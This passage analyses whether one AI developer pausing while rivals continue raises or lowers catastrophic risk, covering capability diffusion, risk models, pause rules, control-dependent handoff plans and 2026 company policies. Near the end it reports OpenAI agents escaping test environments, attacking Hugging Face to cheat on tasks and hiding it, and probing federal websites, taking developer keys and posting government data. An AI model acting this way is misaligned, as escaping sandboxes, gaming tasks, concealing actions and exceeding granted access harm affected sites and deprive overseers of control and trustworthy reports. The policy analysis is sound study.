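The calculation assumes that budgets stay constant and that every developer gets each improvement immediately. The delay would be shorter if budgets grew. At the slowest rate of improvement, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need 10 months instead of 18 if it raised its spending 3.5-fold a year, the rate at which the cost of the largest training runs has been rising. Secrecy makes the delay longer because improvements take time to reach other developers. Pilz and colleagues found that leading developers had largely stopped publishing their methods by 2023, so improvements spread mainly when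 employees changed companies.

Smaller developers may also gain less from each improvement. In an experiment that Epoch AI describes, replacing an older network design with the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sixfold in tiny training runs and 26-fold in runs 30 times larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that the benefit of such an improvement depends on how much compute a developer uses. A rate of progress measured near the frontier may therefore overstate how quickly a small developer can catch up.

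### Moving people, chips and models

Copying a finished model is much cheaper than training one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about a terabyte. If a dangerous model leaks, actors that could never have trained it can use it, and no state can prove to another that it has deleted every copy.

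Barnett, who works at MIRI, studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Researchers might move to countries that do not monitor them, states expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and smugglers might leave no record of where chips went. Barnett judges the spread of chips difficult to reverse, and the spread of better algorithms or dangerous models almost impossible.

Pausing can speed up the movement of researchers and chips to rivals. If one company pauses, its researchers can continue their work by changing employers, and rivals can buy any chips it stops ordering. A national pause is harder to escape, because the researchers would have to emigrate. Barnett points out that relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them in secret. But for the same reason, a few departures could help a rival a great deal. Neither Barnett nor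 Pilz and colleagues measure how many people or chips would move.

Continuing development also spreads dangerous capabilities, because once the leader has trained a dangerous model, others can try to steal it. If the leader stops before then, they have to find the money and chips to train one themselves. Barnett argues that avoiding training such models would cost far less than containing them afterwards.

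### The arithmetic of several dangerous actors

If N actors each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 10 percent, three actors give a 27 percent chance of catastrophe and eight give 57 percent.

In an invented example, a leader has just reached a dangerous capability. Two rivals have half its budget and five have a tenth. The leader needs two more months to finish, after which it can stop everyone else. If it does not pause, it is the only dangerous actor and the risk is 10 percent. If software cuts costs threefold a year, a one-year pause gives the two larger rivals time to reach the same capability, and a two-year pause gives all seven time. If costs fall tenfold a year, a one-year pause is long enough for all seven.

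Safety research during the pause can offset this, but only if other actors use it. Keeping the total risk at 10 percent requires each actor's risk to fall to about 3.5 percent with three actors and 1.3 percent with eight. Suppose a year's pause for safety research cuts the hazard to about 11 percent of its former level, as in Gan's calibration. If all eight actors used what the leader learned, the total risk would be about 9 percent. If only the leader used it, the total risk would be 53 percent with eight actors and 20 percent with three, and the leader would have done better not to pause.

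That comparison depends on first-arrival closure. The pause delays the moment when the leader could stop its rivals, but it does not bring forward the date at which any of them becomes dangerous. Under independent closure, all eight actors eventually become dangerous whether or not the leader pauses, so the risk without a pause is already 57 percent, and anything the leader learns reduces it. Someone who worries that delay will increase the number of dangerous actors is therefore assuming that a quick winner could and would prevent the others from finishing.

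The total risk also changes if the actors' failures are related. Developers use similar methods, so a flaw in one system may be present in all of them. The table gives the total risk, in percent, when each actor's own risk is 10 percent. In the middle column, the shared method has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and if it is, each actor using it has a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

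| Actors | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | All fail or none does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 27 | 17.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 57 | 20 | 10 |

With a partly shared cause, most of the added danger comes from the second and third actors, and later ones add little.

Related risks can also change how companies behave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that can each deploy an AI system now or test it first and deploy later. Going first is most profitable when both systems turn out to be safe. That is more likely when their risks are related, so similar technology makes hasty deployment more likely. But a company whose own tests are imprecise may prefer to wait and learn from its rival's experience. Waiting helps only with harm that people can survive and correct. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe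 system and prevent further damage, which would not be true of an AI takeover.

### The most optimistic actor decides

Having more actors also makes it more likely that one of them will misjudge the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants only what is best for all, estimates the value of the step with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If each member has probability p of judging a harmful step worthwhile, the chance that at least one of the N members takes it is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

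In the paper's example, the harm is as large as the typical error in the estimates, which makes p, the chance that any one member goes ahead, about 16 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 40 percent with three members, about 50 percent with four and 75 percent with eight. Nobody has to be selfish or biased for this to happen. Even if the average estimate is correct, the highest one will usually be too high, and whether anyone goes ahead depends on the highest one. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some, thinking a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

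A voluntary partial pause offers little protection against this error, because the developers that join are likely to be those that already think going ahead is dangerous. The most optimistic developer stays out and can still decide to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues extend the argument to projects that any single member can spoil, such as a treaty that every signatory has to ratify. A pause that needs every developer's consent has this weakness, since the least worried developer can prevent it.

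For groups in which any member can act alone, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members share their evidence, or that each ask what it should believe if all the others think the step is a mistake. In an example where the true value is as likely to be positive as negative, a member of a group of two should go ahead only if its estimate of that value is more than 0.54 times the typical error. In a group of four, the estimate should be larger than the typical error. AI developers would find this restraint harder because they also stand to gain privately from going ahead. However, they read much of the same research, so their errors are probably related, and each additional developer raises the chance of a mistake by less than it would if their errors were independent.

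### Do more competitors race harder?

So far, each actor's risk has stayed the same however many others there are. In Gan's contest between companies, a larger field also makes each company less careful. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if the same delay by every company would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB),

where N is the number of companies and the other symbols have the same meanings as in the three-company contest. Both terms grow with N. A company in a larger field bears a smaller share of the danger it creates, and has more rivals from whom it can win the prize.

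| Companies | Required cut in cumulative hazard | Research share (percent of compute) | Takeoff period (months) | Risk of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| 4 | 0.106 | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |

With four companies, all compute except the fixed 5 percent for safety goes to research, so adding a fifth company makes no further difference.

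Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the companies, so a newcomer raises the risk only by making everyone go faster. In an alternative version, each company's AI is equally dangerous however many others there are. The incentive to race then peaks at three companies, because in a larger field each company has a smaller chance of the prize but its AI is no less dangerous. Companies may therefore spend a smaller share of their compute on research when a fourth joins, but total risk still rises with each additional company from one to five because each adds another source of danger. If four companies all kept spending 50 percent of their compute on research, the risk would be about 84 percent.

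These results do not apply directly to a pause. If one company in a three-way race pauses, it leaves the race for a while, so two equal newcomers would have to join to make it a four-way race. Gan also assumes that every company has the same compute and technology, but companies that arrive late with small budgets would threaten the others less and would probably speed them up less.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that having more firms raises risk even when the industry's total resources stay fixed. Firms in their model divide resources between speed and safety, and the share that goes to speed grows with the number of firms. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect human-level AI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, who helped create the model, explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part,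 so it might as well try to win.

Giving each firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AI safer, because firms spend part of them on safety. If a paused company's chips went to its rivals, the result could depend on how many firms were already competing. According to UChicago Harris, a newcomer could also make private companies more cautious if it were a public project that put safety before speed.

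### What if everyone publishes?

Rapid diffusion can also remove the reason to race. In one version of Gan's model, all companies publish their capability findings immediately, so they advance and finish together, and none can improve its chance of winning by doing more research. Because each company's research speeds up the whole group and adds to the danger from the whole group's AI, each company weighs the full danger against the benefit of finishing sooner. The companies then choose the pace that the best common rule would set, which cuts the risk from 75 to 6 percent.

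Gan notes three limits to this result. Publishers get a head start if they delay publication, companies have a reason to speed up again if they keep research private, and the model leaves out foreign rivals, who can also use published findings. Foreign rivals are the most serious problem for a partial pause. A foreign company could use everything the group published, keep its own findings secret and move ahead. Small developers everywhere would also get each improvement immediately, which is when the access effect is strongest. Open publication could end the race between a few American companies while increasing the number of dangerous actors elsewhere. The model would understate this danger because it covers AI that escapes control but not people who misuse AI.

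### Does a pause slow diffusion enough?

The main counter-argument is that a paused leader leaves others less to copy. As an example of how much compute copying can save, Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model trained by distillation, which means it learned from a larger model, BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and took about 3 percent as much compute to train. If much of the recent fall in costs comes from distillation, costs would fall more slowly once the leader paused.

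How much a pause helps other actors reach dangerous capabilities depends on where the leader stops. If the leader's latest model is already dangerous and others can query or steal it, they can reach a dangerous level during the pause by copying it. If the leader stops earlier, they have to do the remaining research themselves. A pause that begins before the first dangerous model exists is therefore much less likely to increase the number of actors with dangerous capabilities than one that begins afterwards.

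A leader that pauses also gives up some ability to protect others. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers with the best models could use them for defence, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A paused leader gradually loses that advantage in quality, although it can still run more copies of its models than smaller developers can. They also warn that even a much better model may not find a cure for a disease that a weaker one helped create.

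Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The estimates of falling costs come from years when leaders kept releasing stronger models, so they probably overstate how fast costs would fall during a pause. Copying is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because some studies that Epoch AI reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress. A direct test would compare how fast costs fall for developers with and without access to the strongest models. The American crackdown on distillation in late 2026 could provide such a comparison, but new chip restrictions began at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

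When a model first passes a test for a dangerous capability, evaluators could also record how long it takes for models from a second, third and tenth developer to pass, and how much each model cost to train. Keeping the same record for safety methods would show whether they spread as quickly. The AI Safety Index suggests that they do not, since several developers with capable models have published no safety framework.

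## Which kind of pause, and at what point, does best against a racing rival?

A leader can slow down in several ways, and some of those that make its own AI safer make the world more dangerous when a rival keeps racing. Gan compares them in the two-country calibration used earlier, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe under first-arrival closure. Besides a 12-month pause, the comparison covers four kinds of rule:

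- Under a risk ceiling, the leader slows just enough to keep its own hazard below a monthly limit, and moves the compute this frees into safety research.
- Under a model lag, the leader may use only older models in its capability research.
- Under fixed shares, the leader spends a small, constant percentage of its compute on capability research throughout the takeoff period.
- Under a safety floor, safety research gets 25 percent of compute instead of 5, and customers give up the difference, so capability research does not slow.

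The table gives the chance of catastrophe in percent. The third and fourth columns divide the total by whose AI causes the catastrophe, and don't always sum to it because of rounding.

| Rule for the leader | Total risk | From leader's AI | From follower's AI | Shortest catch-up time (months) | Total risk, independent closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause for safety research | 29 | 19 | 10 | 0.0 | 94 |
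| 5% capability research, 25% safety | 41 | 11 | 31 | 4.5 | 86 |
| Safety floor of 25% | 57 | 41 | 16 | 9.9 | 99 |
| 2.5% capability research, 5% safety | 57 | 24 | 33 | 2.9 | 83 |
| 0.85% capability research, 25% safety | 67 | 4 | 64 | 0.0 | 67 |
| 12-month pause, compute to customers | 71 | 53 | 18 | 0.0 | 96 |
| No restraint | 80 | 67 | 13 | 9.9 | 99 |
| Model lag | 87 | 51 | 36 | 3.9 | 97 |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97 | 49 | 47 | 1.5 | 99 |

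The ceiling and the lag rank last. However, when Gan leaves out the follower, they lower the leader's own risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent, respectively.

### Why late slowdowns backfire

At full speed, the leader's hazard reaches Gan's ceiling only in month 13, when the leader is about a third of the way up the capability scale. The ceiling causes up to a year of delay, all of it after that point. The model lag also slows the leader mainly near the end, because Gan uses a lag of 21 months, and a model that old is far behind the newest one only when progress has been fast.

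Meanwhile the follower copies a leader that is already very capable and is no longer pulling away. Under the ceiling, the follower comes within 1.5 months of catching up, but it has learned about safety at only half the leader's ordinary rate. By Gan's equations, a follower that reached the top of the scale at month 30 would have a state hazard of about 0.8 a month, roughly 16 times the ceiling on the leader's entire hazard. Because the ceiling limits only the leader's hazard, total risk can rise even while the leader complies.

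If the leader instead keeps a fixed 5 percent of its compute in capability research, it takes about 33 months to complete the takeoff period rather than 18, with nearly all the extra time in the first half of the capability scale. It crosses the second half in about four months, compared with three at full speed, so the follower has little time to catch up while the leader is both highly capable and slow.

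The AI Futures Project's example of minimum shares also leaves 5 percent for capability research, but the group sees this pattern as a weakness. It wants most of the slowdown to come late, when haste is riskier and smarter AI makes each extra month more useful. That is a good reason to slow down late if the leader has no rival close behind. In Gan's model, however, a racing follower does the most damage during those extra months late in the takeoff period.

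The 97 percent figure doesn't show how well the ceiling that the AI Futures Project proposes would work, because the government could loosen that limit if China sped up, and companies could comply in ways that Gan's model leaves out, such as withdrawing a misaligned model. But a fixed ceiling can use up far more lead than planned. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, complying takes 25 months of lead, and if it is a quarter as productive, complying takes 52. The follower needs only 12 months to catch a leader that stops.

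Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI that builds the next AI, and Anthropic already applies a 14-day version internally, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Such a limit would probably slow a leader most at high capability, when AI does most of the research. But if the 14 days work as a delay, they would reduce the leader's lead far less than the 21-month lag in Gan's comparison.

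### Going slower, or paying with customers' compute

Slowing down further is not always safer. If the leader devotes 0.85 percent of compute to capability research, the smallest share that keeps it ahead until it finishes, its own AI causes almost no catastrophes. But the takeoff period then lasts 47 months, and the total risk is 67 percent, with 64 points of that coming from the follower's AI. If safety research stays at 5 percent of compute, the best constant share for capability research is 2.5 percent, which leaves a 57 percent risk. The rule with a 41 percent risk therefore gets most of its advantage from devoting a larger share of compute to safety research.

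The safety floor also leaves a 57 percent risk, without giving up any lead. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines this option for a single developer with no active rival. Moving compute from customers to safety research, and moving more of it early, cuts that developer's risk from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. For the same loss to customers, cutting capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. Early safety research works better because the knowledge it produces protects against more of the danger still to come, and because customers lose less while models are weaker.

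Actual companies may have less customer compute to take. Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Taking 20 percent of all compute from the customers' share would leave them very little.

Under independent closure, the slowest rule does best instead, with a risk of 67 percent, because the follower has longer to learn about safety and a slow leader gives it less to copy. If each closure rule is equally likely to be closer to the truth, the average risk is about 62 percent for the one-year pause, 64 percent for the rule with 5 percent capability research and 67 percent for the slowest rule. The inputs are too uncertain for such small differences to favor one of the three. All three are well below the average of about 90 percent for an unrestrained race.

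A safer follower also lowers the risk more under fixed compute shares than under a pause. With 7.7 percent of compute in capability research and 25 percent in safety, Gan finds a 90 percent risk under independent closure. The risk falls to 51 percent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's, and to 35 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress. With a one-year pause, the risk is 62 percent in the first of these cases and 47 percent in the second.

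### When should a pause start?

With an 18-month takeoff period, the best one-sided pause in Gan's calibration starts at month 0 and leaves a 29 percent risk. With a 36-month takeoff period, the best pause starts at month 14.8 and leaves a 49 percent risk. In both cases, the leader stops for about 12 months, until the follower catches up.

By Gan's formulas, the leader has covered only about 8 percent of the capability scale by month 14.8. Growth in compute helps explain why a later pause works better. A year's pause at the start of a 36-month takeoff period delays its end by only about two months, because the leader has so long to make up the lost time with new chips. Starting the pause at month 14.8 delays the end by more than four months, which gives the leader more time to learn before it reaches the most dangerous levels.

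Gan also looks at a leader without a rival to see when later safety research would be worth waiting for. A month's delay is worthwhile when

m × A > w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the cumulative hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model for that month. At the start of an 18-month takeoff period, a month of ordinary safety research reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The benefit shrinks as less danger remains ahead and the current model becomes more dangerous. After month 15.9, waiting adds more danger than it removes.

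This calculation assumes that research is equally productive at every stage and that its results never go out of date. The next table relaxes both assumptions for a 12-month pause devoted to safety research, after which the leader resumes its original pace.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start (month) | Fall in risk, starting at once (points) | Fall in risk, best start (points) |
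|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Tripled | All | 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Waiting to pause brings a noticeable gain only if later research is more productive and early findings also lose their value. Even then, the gain is about three percentage points, and the leader still stops less than a fifth of the way up the scale. Assuming that productivity triples may be too cautious, though, because it might rise much more if advanced AI could do most safety research itself.

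### The case for saving the lead

Lead time used for one pause is not available for a later one, and Greenblatt's plans for different amounts of lead time show how limited it can be. With strong international cooperation, he envisages about ten years for safety work. He envisages one to three years if the US government secures the time, and only two to nine months if a company acts alone and has to rely on its own lead. In the last case, he aims for a quick and imperfect handoff, in which humans pass the management of AI development and safety to AI systems.

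*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, recommends that a company with a lead of one to 12 months continue until its AI is just capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, though not yet trustworthy enough to be put in charge. The company would then pause and use that AI to make the handoff safe. The later it pauses, the more safety work its AI can do each month, and the more closely the systems it studies resemble the ones it has to make safe.

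The company should not use up its whole lead this way, because the AI systems that take over will also need time to proceed carefully. Gan's best one-sided pause, however, ends when the follower has caught up. Gan's model counts only who finishes first, not by how much, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of keeping some of the lead.

The plan to stop late depends on keeping a dangerous model under control during the pause. According to the summary, the roadmap appears to assume fairly low risk before handoff if the company uses good control methods, such as close monitoring. In Gan's calibration, just keeping the model that a full-speed leader has at the halfway point carries a hazard of about 5 percent a month. A late pause becomes much more attractive if control can greatly reduce that hazard. If it cannot, the roadmap recommends considering an earlier stop, though it allows some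 loss of control to save time for the handoff. Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome of their plan, because the company has so little time.

They also describe a case in which stopping early gives up almost nothing. If American companies coordinate but cannot protect their models, and China advances mainly by copying them, an early slowdown slows China too. American companies might then advance only as fast as China could without copying, which would give them more time in total. The follower in Gan's calibration, which gets 81 percent of its initial progress from diffusion, is close to this case. The AI Futures Project likewise accepts that weak security is a reason to spend more time at lower capability levels.

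### The case for stopping early

People who want a pause as soon as possible doubt that anyone can stop at exactly the right moment. Governments and companies need time to recognise the danger, agree on a rule and enforce it, and AI keeps improving while they do. Under Gan's calibration, if a leader plans to stop at month 15, halfway up the capability scale, but stops two months late, it will be about three quarters of the way up, and the hazard of keeping its model will have risen from about 5 to 20 percent a month.

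They also dispute that an early pause would use up a fixed supply of political will. A first pause could build the institutions for a second and show people who feel powerless that governments can control the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project agrees that early restraint sets a precedent and teaches regulators how to impose it. It adds that a government that plans to pause later may change its mind, or may still be debating whether AI has reached the agreed threshold after AI has passed more dangerous ones.

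An early pause could also make a later one less likely. Gan cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which a later pause can be worth more. Bostrom also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has measured them. However popular a unilateral pause is, the rival still uses the time to catch up.

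The AI Futures Project is confident that strong restraint should begin by the time AI can fully automate coding, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some members think starting strong restraint immediately would clearly help, while others think it would make little difference or help slightly. All of them favour trying moderate restraint now so that regulators can practise.

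In 2023, Holden Karnofsky wanted a global pause but worried that campaigning for one might produce a partial pause instead. Researchers could move to countries without restrictions, or a ban on large training runs could leave companies free to improve their models in other ways. Loosely enforced rules could remove the most careful people from AI development and leave the rest to race. When such a pause ended, progress might be much faster and international competition more intense than before.

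His view depended on how durable the pause would be. He thought an American law against training runs larger than those at the time would probably be good, even without foreign enforcement, if the public broadly supported it and it lasted until scientists could limit the risks. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next government was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either view.

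### Restarting with more chips

A paused developer can keep adding chips, so it may restart with far more compute than it had when it stopped. This "compute overhang" could then make capability jump. In Gan's calibration, pausing for a year at the start doubles the leader's speed when it resumes, and the leader is still about a third faster at the end of the takeoff period.

A faster restart can be safer or more dangerous. To isolate its effect, Gan assumes that no one learns anything from safety research. Under that assumption, a pause would only add months of danger if compute did not grow. If compute does grow, a year's pause at the start lowers the leader's own risk from 75 to about 70 percent, because the leader then spends less time at each dangerous level. Starting the same pause after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the model the leader keeps during the pause is already too dangerous.

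When safety research is effective, a faster restart also leaves less time for it, as in the earlier example of a leader that learned nothing during its pause. Gan assumes that step hazard rises in proportion to speed. If it rose with the square of speed instead, crossing a stretch twice as fast would double the total step hazard of that stretch.

The extra chips can also help a leader get back ahead of a rival that never paused. They work very well against Gan's follower, which has little research capacity of its own, but they give no such advantage over a rival with equal compute, which has added chips at the same rate and used them all along. A company that pauses alone may therefore face the dangers of a rushed restart without being able to regain its lead.

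The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 scenario includes a mechanism for destroying compute if an international agreement fails. The group considers this mechanism less important for a domestic slowdown. A leader that destroyed its own chips while its rival kept racing would give up its best means of recovering.

The leader could instead keep the chips but use fewer of them for capability research. Compute quadruples in a year, so after a year's pause the leader can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. In Gan's calculation without a rival, the leader's own risk is then about 15 percent, compared with 20 percent if it goes back to using half. The leader would stay ahead of Gan's follower, but it would finish at month 30 instead of month 23, and the follower would be dangerous for longer. Gan does not calculate the total risk in that case.

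### What the favourable cases have in common

One-sided restraint helps most when the leader keeps doing safety research and takes most of the delay before its models become very dangerous. These features also make the results less sensitive to how safety research works. Gan tests ten versions of the safety technology for a leader without a rival. A pause with safety research lowers the risk in all ten, by 21 to 68 percentage points, and fixed shares lower it by 15 to 71. A risk ceiling can lower the risk by up to 74 points or raise it by up to 24, and a model lag can lower it by up to 36 or raise it by up to 12.

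Against a racing rival, a pause also works only if the rival depends heavily on copying the leader and the leader can restart before being overtaken. Temporary rules can be hard to end on time. In 2011, Germany suspended its older nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. A one-sided pause needs a restart condition based on how close the rival is, because a fixed date could come too late if the rival advances faster than expected.

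## What has happened when developers held back while others continued?

Few developers have held back while their rivals continued. The best-known call for a pause, a March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. No leading developer announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched a new AI company, xAI, that July.

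The signatories wanted a common rule, so the outcome shows how hard it was to get one in 2023 but provides little evidence of what happens to a developer that pauses alone. Anthropic had come closer to pausing alone in 2022. According to a 2024 report in TIME, it finished training its first Claude chatbot that summer and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Anthropic had delayed a product and not its research, but the delay clearly did not lead OpenAI to wait.

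In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models could not yet act as agents or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them to prevent those dangers would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two would now greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, Gan's assumption that everything learned from early models protects later ones was badly wrong in 2023 but may be closer to the truth today.

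### Promises to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required, and promised not to train or deploy a model without the safeguards for its level, whatever its competitors did.

Anthropic hoped that other companies would follow. In February 2026, it judged that the plan had partly worked (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and the promise pushed Anthropic to build better safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model reaching a dangerous level would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but that mostly did not happen.

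In the same month, Anthropic removed the unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy. Its main reason was the replacement argument, but it also described three practical problems. First, the inconclusive testing that Karnofsky describes left a weak public case for joint action. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards. RAND, for example, judged that its highest standard of security against theft was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

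This history fits Gan's result that voluntary restraint does not last when each company gains by abandoning it. Anthropic met the required safeguards while their cost was reasonable, and changed the policy before reaching the levels where that cost might have become prohibitive. It made the change openly and gave its reasons. Even so, a rival that slowed down in 2023 because it trusted Anthropic's promise would have found that the promise lasted less than two and a half years.

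Anthropic replaced the promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. The table lists them as of version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
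| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. Since July, AI that only keeps progress steady has not counted, even if progress would have been far slower without it.

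The first commitment is what Carlsmith calls burning a lead, and it lasts only as long as the lead. The second resembles a player's best response in a trust dilemma. Neither applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the case people disagree about most in debates over unilateral pauses. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and it now says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company's judgement at the time.

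The safety policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also take competitors into account. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the danger has changed and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommends some safeguards for the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Under clauses like these, a less careful developer could cause the leading developers to weaken their safeguards even if it never overtakes them.

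Some of the strongest criticism comes from current and former employees of these companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. He believes Anthropic is trying its best but has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

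Anthropic's defence is that it can do more good as a leading developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives hiring as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The quick spread of safety frameworks after 2023 supports his argument. But the companies that adopted these frameworks have since made them depend on what rivals do, so Anthropic's influence may be weaker when a practice would make a company fall behind.

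### OpenAI's two pauses

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents did this to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed it (Martin, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). OpenAI then paused frontier training and moved resources into safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause covered only some of the company's training (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*). It is uncertain how long the pause lasted. The Associated Press dates it to July, but TIME and ABC News reported it on August 18.

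The pause did not stop OpenAI from releasing new models. In early September, the company launched GPT-6 Astra, which Axios describes as a major advance in science, coding and cybersecurity. Five days later, OpenAI announced that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. Anyone judging OpenAI's pace by its releases would have seen no slowdown and might have thought it was speeding up.

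OpenAI paused again in late September, this time stopping training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company made the decision hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Some had found developer keys for a Department of Education site, and others had posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that agents had also escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend because the security improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

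OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as AI developed. This condition depends on the company's own safeguards, whereas the end of the best one-sided pause in Gan's calibration depends on how close rivals are. A company that keeps to OpenAI's condition could lose its lead if the safeguards take longer than expected.

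The second pause may also have set OpenAI back less than it would have at another time. Earlier in September, the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because heavy use of Astra had left it short of compute, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Pausing training could free some chips for customers. Three days after news of the second pause, OpenAI presented many new products at its annual developer conference.

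### How rivals responded

Competitors first responded by calling for everyone to slow down. On September 12, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed it, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei described the Hugging Face attack as a warning to the whole industry. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over the entire internet.

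Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it. Training would continue. His plan has three steps: placing evaluators inside companies, agreeing on limits among democracies, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step alone. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. His promise came within days, but it covered a practice that slows development only a little, and the slowdown itself was left to a later agreement.

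This is roughly what one would expect from Gan's contest between companies, and Martin also sees a prisoner's dilemma between Anthropic and OpenAI. Altman had already told staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals. He also said publicly that OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption.

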